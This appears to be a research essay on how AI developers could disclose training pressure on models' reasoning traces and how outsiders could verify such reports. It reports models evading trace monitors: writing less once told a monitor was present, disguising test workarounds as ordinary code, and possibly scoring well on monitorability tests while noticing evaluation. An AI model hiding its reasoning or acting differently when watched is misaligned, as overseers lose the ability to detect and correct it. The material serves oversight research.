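| Practice | "We did not penalise talk of misbehaviour" | "No reward depended on the reasoning field" | "No training signal depended on written reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on filtered traces | Depends on the filter | True | False |
| Length penalty | True | False | False |
| Language reward | True | False | False |
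| Grader told to ignore the trace | Unknown until someone tests the grader | Unknown until someone tests the grader | Unknown until someone tests the grader |
| Reasoning in the visible output | Depends on the grader | True | False |

The blogger thezvi sets an even stricter standard in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that any use of a trace monitor's findings that affects this model or a later one puts some pressure on traces. By that standard, a developer that reads traces and then repairs its training tasks can't make the claim either. It would be more useful for developers to describe their practices than to argue about which ones count as training against the trace.

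### Five grades of statement

Developers' statements about this subject range from nothing at all to figures that an outside reviewer has examined.

The lowest grade of disclosure is saying nothing, and a general description of training is little better. The training paragraph in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking is as general as the one for Astra. It would be true whether or not a grader read the reasoning traces, and OpenAI later found that a grader had read them.

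A general policy shows outsiders what the developer intends. Anthropic's addition to the Opus 4.5 card is roughly this kind of disclosure, because it describes a continuing practice rather than the result of a check on that model. A policy can also be less settled than it sounds. thezvi quotes an observer who wrote in March 2025 that Anthropic had a policy against putting strong pressure on traces, but the exposure of Opus 4's traces, described earlier, suggests that Anthropic's position was less clear.

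A factual statement about a specific model commits the developer to a claim that could turn out to be false. In the gpt-oss card, for example, OpenAI names the models and rules out any direct pressure on their reasoning. It also warns that the traces may contain language that breaks its safety policies, and that developers should filter them before showing them to users. Anyone who runs the models can check whether the traces look unrestricted, which gives the claim a little outside support. But OpenAI is describing what it decided to do, and its accidental grading of other models' reasoning shows that developers don't always carry out such decisions.

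An adequate report would include a figure for how much of the training a pressure affected, such as Anthropic's figure of about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview. With a number, outsiders can compare models, ask what the number measures and notice when the developer revises it.

The highest grade also requires a named reviewer and evidence about the effects. OpenAI's account of its accidental grading, together with Redwood Research's review, comes closest to meeting it, but OpenAI withheld the size of the training runs.

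A report can earn a higher grade while disclosing worse news. A developer that reports 8% looks worse than a competitor that reports nothing, even if the competitor's figure would have been 20%. Greenblatt wanted companies to face criticism for leaving out important information, so that disclosing something embarrassing would not be worse for them than omitting it.

### The fields of a full report

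**Signals that took the trace as input.** The developer should list everything that received any part of the trace and could affect training, including reward code, preference models, filters for training examples and human raters. If the model reasons in its visible output, the list should include graders of that output. It should also include indirect uses, such as fixing a task after a monitor found cheating in a trace. This field comes first because the developer can fill it in from its records without judging which pressures were significant.

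A report should state what each training signal rewarded or penalised and whether the tasks left room for cheating, because the same exposure can be harmless or damaging depending on whether candid reasoning reduced the model's reward. Because of spillover, it should also cover output graders that penalised admissions or suspicious explanations, even if those graders were never given a trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether spillover could also lead a model to encode its reasoning.

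An adequate report would include the stage of training at which the pressure was applied and the kinds of task affected. Pressure near the end of training may matter more than its share of episodes suggests, since little training follows that could undo it. The kinds of task matter because the affected tasks may be the ones where a monitor is most needed. Naming them also makes the report testable. After Anthropic named the tasks in which its error had occurred, a commenter on Redwood Research's post wondered whether the model's control over its reasoning traces differed between those tasks and software engineering.

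A report should give the percentage of episodes affected and define the total it is based on. Redwood Research could not tell whether OpenAI's figure of 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking referred to all reinforcement learning or only to the portion in which traces were graded. A report should also distinguish episodes in which a grader had access to the trace from episodes that the developer then used to update the model. Because weak pressure accumulates, someone outside the company should know the number of episodes as well as the percentage.

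**The grader's measured sensitivity to the trace.** This field separates exposure from influence. Redwood Research suggested comparing the average reward from graders that see the trace with the average from graders that don't, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of rewards in training:

$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{with trace}} - R_{\text{without trace}}\right]}{\sigma_R}$$

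However, one overall average isn't enough. If the trace raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, $s$ is zero. A rare penalty also barely changes $s$. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the grader lowers the reward from 1 to 0 in the one episode in a thousand where the trace contains an admission of a desire for power. The average difference is 0.001, so the size of $s$ is 0.002. On those episodes alone, it is 2.

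A developer could look for such penalties with a test that Redwood Research describes, which is to change the trace, leave the rest of the episode alone and check whether the reward changes. Inserting an admission would measure how the grader treats admissions, even if the model rarely makes them. This would have been a better test of Redwood's power-seeking scenario than OpenAI's general comparison of graders. The test can still miss a penalty for something nobody thought to insert.

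**The origin of supervised traces.** The report should name the model or people that wrote the example traces, the filters applied to them, and any training pressure on the reasoning of the model that wrote them. Otherwise a developer could report applying no pressure to reasoning during reinforcement learning, even though the model had inherited habits from an earlier model whose reasoning was trained under pressure. Redwood Research also mentions that the examples might show models clearly doing some reasoning that they never write down, which a new model could learn to do too.

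**Known errors.** For each error, the report should give the cause, the date of discovery, the models affected and the developer's response, including whether it retrained the model or accepted the damage. One of Anthropic's errors affected three models before the company noticed it, so an error in one report is often a reason to correct others.

**How the developer searched for exposure.** "We found none" is only as informative as the search behind it. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed Anthropic's 8% error. If the samples are independent and the reader recognises a trace when it appears, the chance of missing an exposure that affects a share $q$ of episodes is

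$$(1 - q)^{100}$$

If 8% of inputs contain traces, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is about 1 in 4,000. The chance is 22% if the share is 1.5%, as OpenAI reported, and 99% if it is 0.01%. To be 95% confident that exposure is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 random inputs without traces. An automatic scan of every input would be better, provided someone has tested it on inputs that do contain traces. Redwood Research also suggests checking the most influential parts of training separately, since a random sample of the whole run would contain few episodes from the end.

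### An invented example

The report below is for Plover 2, a fictional model. All of its figures are made up, and they are not suggested limits.

| Field | Public version | Added for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that read reasoning | A length counter; a preference model for office tasks, by mistake; output graders, when the model reasoned in its response | The code that assembles each grader's input, and 500 complete inputs |
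| What they rewarded | The length counter took up to 0.1 off the reward for very long traces. The preference model rewarded helpfulness. Output graders penalised false claims about test results | The exact length formula and the graders' instructions |
| Stage | Length counter and output graders: all of reinforcement learning. Preference model: the final third | Exact training steps and the mix of tasks |
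| Share of episodes | Length counter: 100%. Output graders: 100%, with reasoning in 3% of responses. Preference model: 0.6% exposed, 0.4% used in training | 40 million episodes in total; the preference model saw traces in 240,000, of which 160,000 were used in training |
| Sensitivity of the preference model | Seeing the trace lowered scores by 0.01 standard deviations on average, and by 0.3 after testers inserted an admission of cheating | Results for 2,000 altered traces; natural admissions in about 1 of 5,000 exposed episodes, so about 32 of those used in training |
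| Origin of supervised traces | Plover 1, which had 2% exposure. Filters removed wrong answers and mixed languages | The filters and a sample of discarded traces |
| Known errors | A change to the logging code sent traces to the preference model. The developer found this after training, fixed the code and did not retrain | The incident report and a list of other models trained with the same code |
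| Search | An automatic scan of all grader inputs. Staff then read 3,000 random inputs and found no further exposure | The scan's code and its results on deliberately planted traces |

An outsider reading the public version would learn that the preference model penalised admissions of cheating, which is worrying, but would not learn how often. A reviewer would know that it happened about 32 times in 40 million episodes, and could publish the conclusion that the model probably learned little from so few cases. The exposure inherited from Plover 1 might deserve more attention.

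OpenAI and METR have already tried something like this division. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered what METR called an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Lucas Sato said in a comment that METR had redacted further details and specific language about the checklist from the public report, and that no redaction affected its conclusions. Readers still need the exact language, because a denial can mean several different things. In most cases a developer could publish the questions and its answers word for word and share the supporting detail only with reviewers.

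### Would such a report give away trade secrets?

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the commercial objection that disclosing the causes of obfuscation reveals how a company trains its models. They therefore think developers are much less likely to disclose these causes than measurements of the traces. They score 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on each of five scales, and optimisation pressure on the trace gets 12 points out of 25. It scores 5 for informativeness, since they regard it as the best-documented cause of obfuscation. It scores only 1 for how well outsiders could verify it and 2 for implementation feasibility, a scale on which 1 means a substantial risk to intellectual property.

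The objection is serious, but a single score for all optimisation pressure combines facts that differ greatly in sensitivity. Competitors would learn much more from the design of a successful reward than from the percentage of episodes affected by a bug. A score of 5 on the feasibility scale means that there is no such risk and that some developers already provide the information. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published exposure percentages by May 2026, so disclosing those percentages would presumably deserve more than 2. Davies and Bearman treat their precise rankings as indicative because they defined only the ends of each scale.

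Among the report's fields, the objection is weakest for known errors. A logging bug is of no use to competitors, and admitting to one mainly risks the developer's reputation. The search method is hardly more commercially sensitive, and sharing it would help other developers find their own errors. The grader's sensitivity is a ratio that reveals almost nothing about how the grader works, yet Redwood Research considered it one of the more useful numbers missing from OpenAI's post.

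Listing the training signals computed from the trace is also fairly safe if the public version names only their type, since companies are already known to use preference models and length penalties. Disclosing what the signals rewarded is more sensitive. DeepSeek and Mistral published the components of their rewards, but a company that sells access to a closed model has more to lose by doing so. If it had found a way to improve a model by rewarding certain steps in its reasoning, the exact reward might be among its most valuable methods. The company could publish a description of what the reward favoured and share the formula only with reviewers.

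The origin of supervised traces falls somewhere in between. Davies and Bearman give the composition of trace data a 2 for feasibility. A good filter may have taken months to develop, but a developer gives away much less by saying only that the traces came from its own previous model and that the filter did not remove mentions of misbehaviour.

Details about the training stage and the kinds of task affected can reveal more about a company's training than is obvious. Competitors could infer from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview that the three affected kinds of task made up at least about 8% of its reinforcement learning. That is only a lower bound, and Anthropic was evidently willing to reveal it. But a series of precise reports could still show where a company was investing, so broad categories are a reasonable compromise for the public version.

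The total number of episodes is the hardest figure to handle because it is commercially sensitive and the share of exposed episodes is difficult to interpret without it. Publishing that share with the number of exposed episodes would let readers calculate the total. In the Plover example, even the reviewer's figure of 32 would reveal the total if published with the other two rates used to calculate it. OpenAI partly solved this problem by comparing the accidental grading with its deliberate experiments. A reviewer who knows the total could confirm such a comparison without publishing the total.

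Most of the report could be public, with the formulas, the detailed task mix and the size of the run reserved for reviewers. A developer might still call something a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't check this when the text is redacted. Reviewers should therefore see the redacted material and say publicly whether the redactions were justified, as METR did for Anthropic's pilot risk report.

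## Is it more useful to know the pressures or to measure the reasoning?

Knowing the pressures helps an outsider decide how far to trust a harmless-looking trace. Measuring monitorability shows how much a monitor can still detect, whatever caused any decline. Measurements revealed that GPT-6 Astra's traces had become much harder to monitor, even though OpenAI believes that graders put no significant pressure on them. But measurements can miss the loss of rare admissions, and a report on the pressures would help evaluators look for that loss.

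### How pressure changes the value of a clean trace

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is misaligned. A monitor reads a large sample of its traces and finds nothing suspicious. If 99% of aligned models would produce such a clean sample, and 20% of misaligned models would too, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 0.011$$

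The clean traces have lowered the probability from 5% to about 1.1%. Now suppose a grader penalised candid talk of bad intentions during training, so that 80% of misaligned models would produce clean traces. The same calculation then gives about 4.1%, so the outsider has learned very little from the same text.

An outsider who thinks it equally likely that there was or wasn't pressure would estimate about 2.6%. That estimate is too pessimistic in one case and too optimistic in the other, and a truthful report on the pressures would correct it.

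Pressure does less to weaken the evidence from a suspicious sample. If aligned models still look suspicious 1% of the time, such a sample raises the probability of misalignment to about 81% without the pressure and 51% with it, and either probability would justify an investigation.

All of these numbers are invented. The most important one is the share of misaligned models that would look clean, and nobody can work it out from a list of graders. A report on pressures can give an outsider reason to think that this share has risen, but it can't show by how much. A monitorability test estimates something closer to it. Researchers get a model to misbehave in known ways and count how often a monitor notices, but the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour they tested.

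### The case for measuring results

Davies and Bearman make the most detailed case for reporting results. They argue that measurements of the traces are easier for developers to report and for outsiders to verify than causes are, and that they tell us more about the current state of monitorability. Measurements can also detect damage from spillover or inheritance that the developer doesn't know about.

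The 21 scored disclosures came from research papers, developers' documents and other sources. The five scales cover informativeness, verifiability, feasibility, whether a validated way of measuring the property exists, and how easily a developer could collect the information. For the original July 2026 version, one author assigned the scores and the other reviewed them. They then asked about ten researchers whether the leading candidates' scores seemed reasonable and whether anything important was missing, so the consultation was a weaker check on candidates with low scores.

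Optimisation pressure scored 12 points out of 25, and only training aimed at improving monitorability scored lower, with 11. Optimisation pressure scored 5 for informativeness, but so did several higher-scoring candidates, so doubling the weight of that criterion would not have changed the outcome.

Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions and choose at least one indicator for each, rather than simply taking the five indicators with the highest totals. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the model's actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must add to what the monitor could learn from actions alone. The table also shows how they rated the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026.

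| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Score out of 25 | Rating of all three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | 22 for access, 17 for architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness | A rating from 0 to 4 of how easily a person can follow the trace | 18 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from three kinds of test | 19 to 20 | Partial |
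| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | 19 | Partial |
| Uplift | How much the trace improves monitoring compared with actions alone | 16 | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude from the audit that reporting all five properties is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each. This is generous, because only uplift earned a full rating. A partial rating typically means a developer covered only one method or domain, published in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Developers also define and test the same property differently, so outsiders can't easily compare one developer with another.

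Davies and Bearman leave the middle of each scale undefined, and they acknowledge that they didn't have several people score the candidates independently and check how closely the scores matched.

Their treatment of architecture also weakens the case for leaving out optimisation pressure. Architecture scored 2 for feasibility, the same as optimisation pressure, and was less informative. They included it anyway because a trace can give false reassurance if the model does much of its reasoning elsewhere, and they dealt with the commercial objection by limiting disclosure to qualified third parties. A developer could report training pressures in the same way. Architecture scored higher for verifiability, 3 against 1, but a score of 1 means that outsiders depend completely on trust. That score seems too low if a reviewer can inspect the code that assembles a grader's input.

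### A compromise between causes and results

One candidate on the list is the change in faithfulness across post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. A developer would run the same tests before and after post-training and report the difference. This measures what training did to the traces without revealing how the developer trained the model. The candidate scored 18, and Davies and Bearman partly adopted it by asking for faithfulness results from both points.

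They want three kinds of test because a trace can be unfaithful in different ways:

- A cue test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the trace should acknowledge it. A model that gives some other justification may be rationalising.
- A perturbation test alters the trace and checks whether performance changes as expected. If the model does just as well with a damaged trace, the written steps probably weren't doing the work.
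- A paraphrasing test, like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, checks whether the model was storing information in the exact wording.

A large fall across post-training would be useful to know about even if the developer kept its rewards secret. But the comparison can't show which part of post-training caused the fall, and it misses damage already present at the start. If the starting model had already learned to write guarded traces from other models' outputs, both measurements would reflect that habit and the difference could be zero.

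The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Korbak argues in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that researchers sometimes overstate unfaithfulness because they test models on tasks that don't require a trace. On those tasks the model can write reasoning that is only for show, whereas on hard tasks it needs the trace as working memory. A developer that measured only easy tasks could therefore report alarming results about a model whose traces are dependable on hard ones.

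### How a good score can mislead

OpenAI scores its models with tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some of the tests change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. Others ask the monitor to identify the steps the model took, or to predict a property of the output, such as whether the code exploits its tests. The score, called g-mean², combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of negative cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

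$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the negative ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it never clears anything.

For the tests that add a hint, OpenAI estimates how often the model shows the behaviour with the hint, $\hat p_1$, and without it, $\hat p_0$. It sensibly leaves out every case where $\hat p_1 - \hat p_0 \le 0$, because a monitor can't detect an influence that didn't occur. The score therefore covers only influences that the testers introduced and that worked. A model could stop making a rare admission that no test elicits and keep the same score, as in Redwood Research's example of a model that learns to hide its wish for power.

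A developer could also improve its score by choosing favourable tests or training the model on similar ones. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests partly to make such gaming harder. They also expect inconsistent results to expose a developer that improves one indicator and neglects the others. But letting developers choose their own tests allows them to pick flattering ones and makes developers harder to compare.

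A capable model might even influence its own score. OpenAI gave Astra coding tasks that it could complete only by cheating and told it to be either more or less monitorable. Astra couldn't make its cheating easier to detect, but it could make it harder. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about the same under both instructions. A misaligned model with Astra's abilities could therefore get a good score by writing normally during a test and then become less open in use, if it could tell the two apart. In simulations of ordinary coding work, Astra's traces showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

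### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" when it released Astra in September 2026. Most of the decrease came from things Astra didn't write down. At medium reasoning effort, its traces were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty.

When OpenAI compared traces of equal length, the gap narrowed for longer traces but remained in some cases. In one set of health questions, the test's intervention changed Astra's answers, while the traces contained what looked like an independent reason for them. A test on destructive actions showed the same pattern. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol was more explicit about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment.

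Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though not always because Astra was more open. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skillfully. Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions generally did worse with Astra.

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. In the first row of the table, the models had instructions to answer badly on purpose and hide this from a monitor that read the trace.

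| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong answers that the monitor caught | Nearly 100% | Under 11% | OpenAI |
| Human working time of maths problems that the model solves half the time without a trace | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | UK AISI |
| Instructions about the trace that the model followed | 48% | 93% | UK AISI |

AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training, and it makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

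In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. The trace-only monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. After OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was in use, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had told Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks had no trace. A monitor that also had access to the actions still caught every successful attack.

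OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. When Astra worked on difficult maths problems in secret, a monitor with full access always noticed. The main risk therefore seems to be misbehaviour that needs little or no written reasoning, but the range of tasks that Astra can do without a trace has grown considerably. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* proposes a two-part safety argument that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its trace, and that a monitor can detect any that the trace makes possible. A developer can support the first part only by testing the model without a trace, not by reporting on grading.

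OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading traces. OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests had shown that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

### What the press reported about Astra's architecture

About two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. In this design, the model runs part of its network several times before it writes the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, explains that this saves computing power but leaves some of the reasoning unwritten. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared the design to a method Geiping and colleagues published in 2025.

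Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The written norm is weaker, as the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI co-founded, asks developers only to prefer architectures that need a trace for long reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods offer similar insight. Several experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might take the technique much further.

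Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He and colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Tech Brew also reports that he thinks OpenAI's ability to rely on traces is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are better at controlling what they write. Davies and Bearman say OpenAI has not fully confirmed the reported architecture.

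OpenAI's system card does not settle whether architecture contributed to the fall in monitorability. OpenAI says architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, but that statement doesn't cover the shorter traces or Astra's greater ability to work without a trace. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with architecture being a significant factor in the fall. Both could be right, because a model might gain control over its traces for one reason and need them less for another.

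### Would a report on grading have given warning?

If OpenAI had published only a report on grading, outsiders would probably have trusted clean traces from Astra too much. The report would have listed no significant direct pressure, by OpenAI's account, so readers would have used a figure closer to the 20% in the earlier example than to the 80%.

A fuller report on pressures might have raised some doubts. OpenAI had changed its grading during reinforcement learning to improve alignment, which could have caused spillover, and any reward for brevity would have been relevant to the shorter traces. But these facts would probably not have let anyone predict the size of the change. OpenAI had access to all the details of the training and was still investigating the causes when it released the model. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that Astra's tendency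 to write out less of its reasoning was unintentional. A list of the pressures a developer meant to apply would be a poor guide to side effects like this one.

Buck Shlegeris had warned about this some months earlier in Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading. He thought it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing training on traces, because that might not be enough to keep the traces monitorable. Astra seems to support his view. But his warning was about priorities, and Redwood also asked OpenAI for more detail about its graders in the same review.

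Information about grading became more useful once the tests showed a problem. If OpenAI's statement is correct, researchers can spend less time investigating direct grading and more on other possible causes. The cause also affects what OpenAI should do next, since it hopes to reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs and can't tell from the monitorability score which change to undo.

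### Reporting opaque serial depth

A model's architecture limits how much it can compute between one written token and the next, though architecture is neither a training pressure nor a measurement of the traces. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this limit by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as the text of its trace.

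An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, writes the next token and then continues from the text. However long the trace becomes, the longest unwritten stretch is about one pass through the network. Redwood Research measures this stretch as steps in a circuit in which each gate combines two numbers into one. Adding 8,192 numbers in pairs takes 13 rounds, because $2^{13} = 8{,}192$, so the formula contains logarithms. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, internal vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

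$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\right)$$

With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all 60 layers twice for each token would double the depth to 10,320, the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers. If the model instead passed its internal state through 1,000 consecutive steps without writing text, the depth would be about 5.2 million. Redwood Research found no open-weight model with an ordinary trace whose depth was above 17,000.

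The formula helps settle an argument about looping. Sebastian Raschka considers much of the reaction to Astra hype, because looping just reuses layers. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs 22 layers twice, so it behaves roughly like a model with 44. The formula supports his view for two passes. But a developer could add more passes, and Redwood Research estimates that even doubling the depth is equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models. Outsiders therefore need a number for Astra more than they need to know whether it counts as "looped".

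Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish such numbers. An outside evaluator would verify the rough distribution of depths across all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Interviews with staff and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough for this, so the evaluator might not need to see the architecture. Developers would also share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training methods, have outside experts review it, and publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning.

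Developers can calculate a model's depth before training it, but they can measure its monitorability only once there is something to test. However, Redwood Research defined depth so that ordinary training after the initial stage doesn't affect it, even if a developer penalises length heavily or supervises the trace. A model trained to hide its intentions would have the same depth as an otherwise identical model that stated them openly. The measure also has technical flaws. Redwood Research thinks it overstates the concern about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose high depth comes from long chains of very small calculations.

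Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for a broader approach in "The case for reasoning transparency", published by the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026. As Davies and Bearman summarise the essay, it calls for better measurement, for commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures, and for more scrutiny of training practices that could encourage opaque reasoning. Developers that move away from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not declined. A steady monitorability score would be the obvious evidence, but it can miss rare concealment, so the training would still need scrutiny.

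### Reading both kinds of evidence together

If outsiders could have only one kind of information, measurements would be more useful, because they can reveal damage from causes that nobody reported or understood. Reports on pressures are most valuable when the measurements look good, because the reports can show which kinds of candour the tests should have checked. The table assumes that the developer searched properly for pressures and that the tests included realistic, difficult tasks.

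| | Measured monitorability is high | Measured monitorability is low or falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Little pressure against candid reasoning** | Clean traces are fairly good evidence that the model doesn't engage in the kinds of misbehaviour tested. Untested kinds remain uncertain. | Direct grading is an unlikely cause. Architecture, spillover, inheritance and a reduced need for the trace are better suspects. Clean traces are weak evidence, so monitors should rely more on actions. Astra belongs here if OpenAI's statement is correct. |
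| **Substantial pressure against candid reasoning** | Traces may still reveal the kinds of misbehaviour tested, but the model may have stopped admitting whatever the grader penalised. Evaluators should test for that specifically before they trust a clean trace. | The pressure is a leading suspect, though only a comparison with a model trained without it could confirm this. Clean traces provide little reassurance, and later models should not learn from them without further checks. |

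## How could outsiders check a report?

Outsiders could check a report on training pressures against the developer's records, which include the text each grader received, the code that computed the rewards, and copies of the model saved during training. Tests of the finished model can't replace these records. So far, outside reviewers have worked mainly from documents, interviews and the models themselves, and have needed the developer's permission to see anything private.

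### What the finished model can't show

A model's parameters result from many small updates and don't record what a grader had read before each one. A developer could train the same model twice from the same starting point, with the same random choices, giving the grader only the output in the first run and both the output and the trace in the second. If the grader ignored the trace, every reward and update would be the same in both runs, and the finished models would be identical. No test of the model could then expose a false claim that no grader had access to the traces in the second run.

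If the reasoning trace affected the scores used in training, the resulting model would differ from one trained without that influence, but outsiders have only one of the two to test. For example, a coding agent that special-cases a test without mentioning it in its reasoning may have learned to hide the plan from a grader. It may also have learned to write tersely from terse examples, or be capable enough to make the edit without working it out in writing. Tests can make one of these explanations more likely but will rarely rule out the others.

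This limit still applies to open-weight models, though outsiders can test them without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists such evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Reading what the graders received

The simplest check is to read a random sample of grader inputs and look for reasoning traces. If a share $q$ of all grader inputs contain traces, a sample of $n$ inputs will miss them all with probability $(1 - q)^n$, so $n$ has to be about $3/q$ for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

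| Share of inputs that contain a trace | Chance that 100 inputs reveal it | Chance that 1,000 inputs reveal it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | Over 99.9% | About 200 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | About 30,000 |

At a minute per input, reading 30,000 would take 500 hours.

These figures apply only if the inspector recognises every trace. An inspector who overlooks half of them needs twice as many inputs. Redwood Research says an inspector would need to know that traces weren't supposed to be there, and suspects that miscommunication may have contributed to Anthropic's accidental grading.

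The formula also assumes that the reviewer draws each input independently and at random from the whole run. Then it doesn't matter whether the errors are spread evenly or all come from a few environments (an environment is a training task together with the code that runs and scores it). But a reviewer who reads several inputs from each of a few environments is less likely to find an error that is concentrated in some of them. Suppose all environments are the same size, and an error exposes the trace in every episode of 8% of them. A reviewer who picks ten environments and reads ten inputs from each has made only ten independent checks, because the inputs from one environment either all have the error or all lack it, and the chance of finding the error falls to 57%.

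Clustering can also reduce the number of inputs that need to be read. If a run has 500 environments and one faulty environment supplies 0.01% of the episodes, reading one input from each environment will find the fault with 500 inputs instead of 30,000. This works only if the fault appears in every episode from that environment. For example, if the trace reaches the grader only when the model fails to close its reasoning tag, one input per environment could easily miss the fault.

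Errors can also cluster in time. If 0.01% of a run's episodes are affected and all of them fall in the last 1% of the run, they make up 1% of that part, and sampling 300 inputs from it gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Redwood Research notes that sampling is harder before a developer has trained any production model, because it may not yet have a representative set of environments.

The reviewer should draw the sample from a complete list of graders. If the developer draws it, any grader the developer forgot to report will probably be missing from the sample too. Even a sample with no traces only sets an upper limit on the exposure rate. Finding none in 3,000 inputs would support a claim that exposure was below 0.1%, the target Anthropic has reportedly set itself. In a run of 40 million episodes, up to 40,000 could still have been exposed.

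### Changing the trace and scoring again

A reviewer who can run the reward code can use Redwood Research's test, described earlier, by changing only the trace in a random sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. The reviewer has to edit the stored episode before the code assembles the grader's input, because a later edit would bypass the code that may have leaked the trace.

If the grader is an ordinary program with no randomness, any difference in reward proves that the reward depended on the trace. If 3,000 randomly chosen episodes show no difference, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the same kind of change would affect the reward in fewer than 0.1% of episodes.

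A language model acting as grader may give different scores to the same input. Redwood Research thinks that an automatic test could probably still spot effects larger than this random variation. How small an effect it could detect depends on the number of episodes. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores that one input receives when the grader scores it repeatedly, and suppose the reviewer scores $m$ episodes once with the original trace and once with the trace removed. If removing the trace has about the same effect in each episode, the smallest average effect that the test is likely to detect is

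$$\delta_{\min} \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If scores on a ten-point scale vary with a standard deviation of one point, 1,000 episodes are enough to detect an average effect of about 0.13 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many episodes.

With enough episodes, this test could detect much weaker influences than OpenAI's comparison of graders could. In the diffuse case that worried Redwood's reviewer, access to the trace shifts the score by one point in 1% of episodes. If the shifts all go the same way, the average effect is 0.01 points, and detecting it takes about 157,000 episodes. That is a lot for an outsider to grade, but a small fraction of a training run with many millions of episodes.

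Removing the trace tests its overall effect on the score, while adding an admission of cheating tests whether the grader penalises such admissions. Swapping in a trace from another attempt at the same task is harder to interpret, because the swaps may raise about as many scores as they lower and leave the average unchanged. The reviewer should then compare how far individual scores move after a swap with how far they move when the grader scores an identical input twice. A swapped trace may also contradict the output, and a grader that checks consistency would react to the mismatch. That reaction would prove that the grader reads the trace, but not that it penalises candour.

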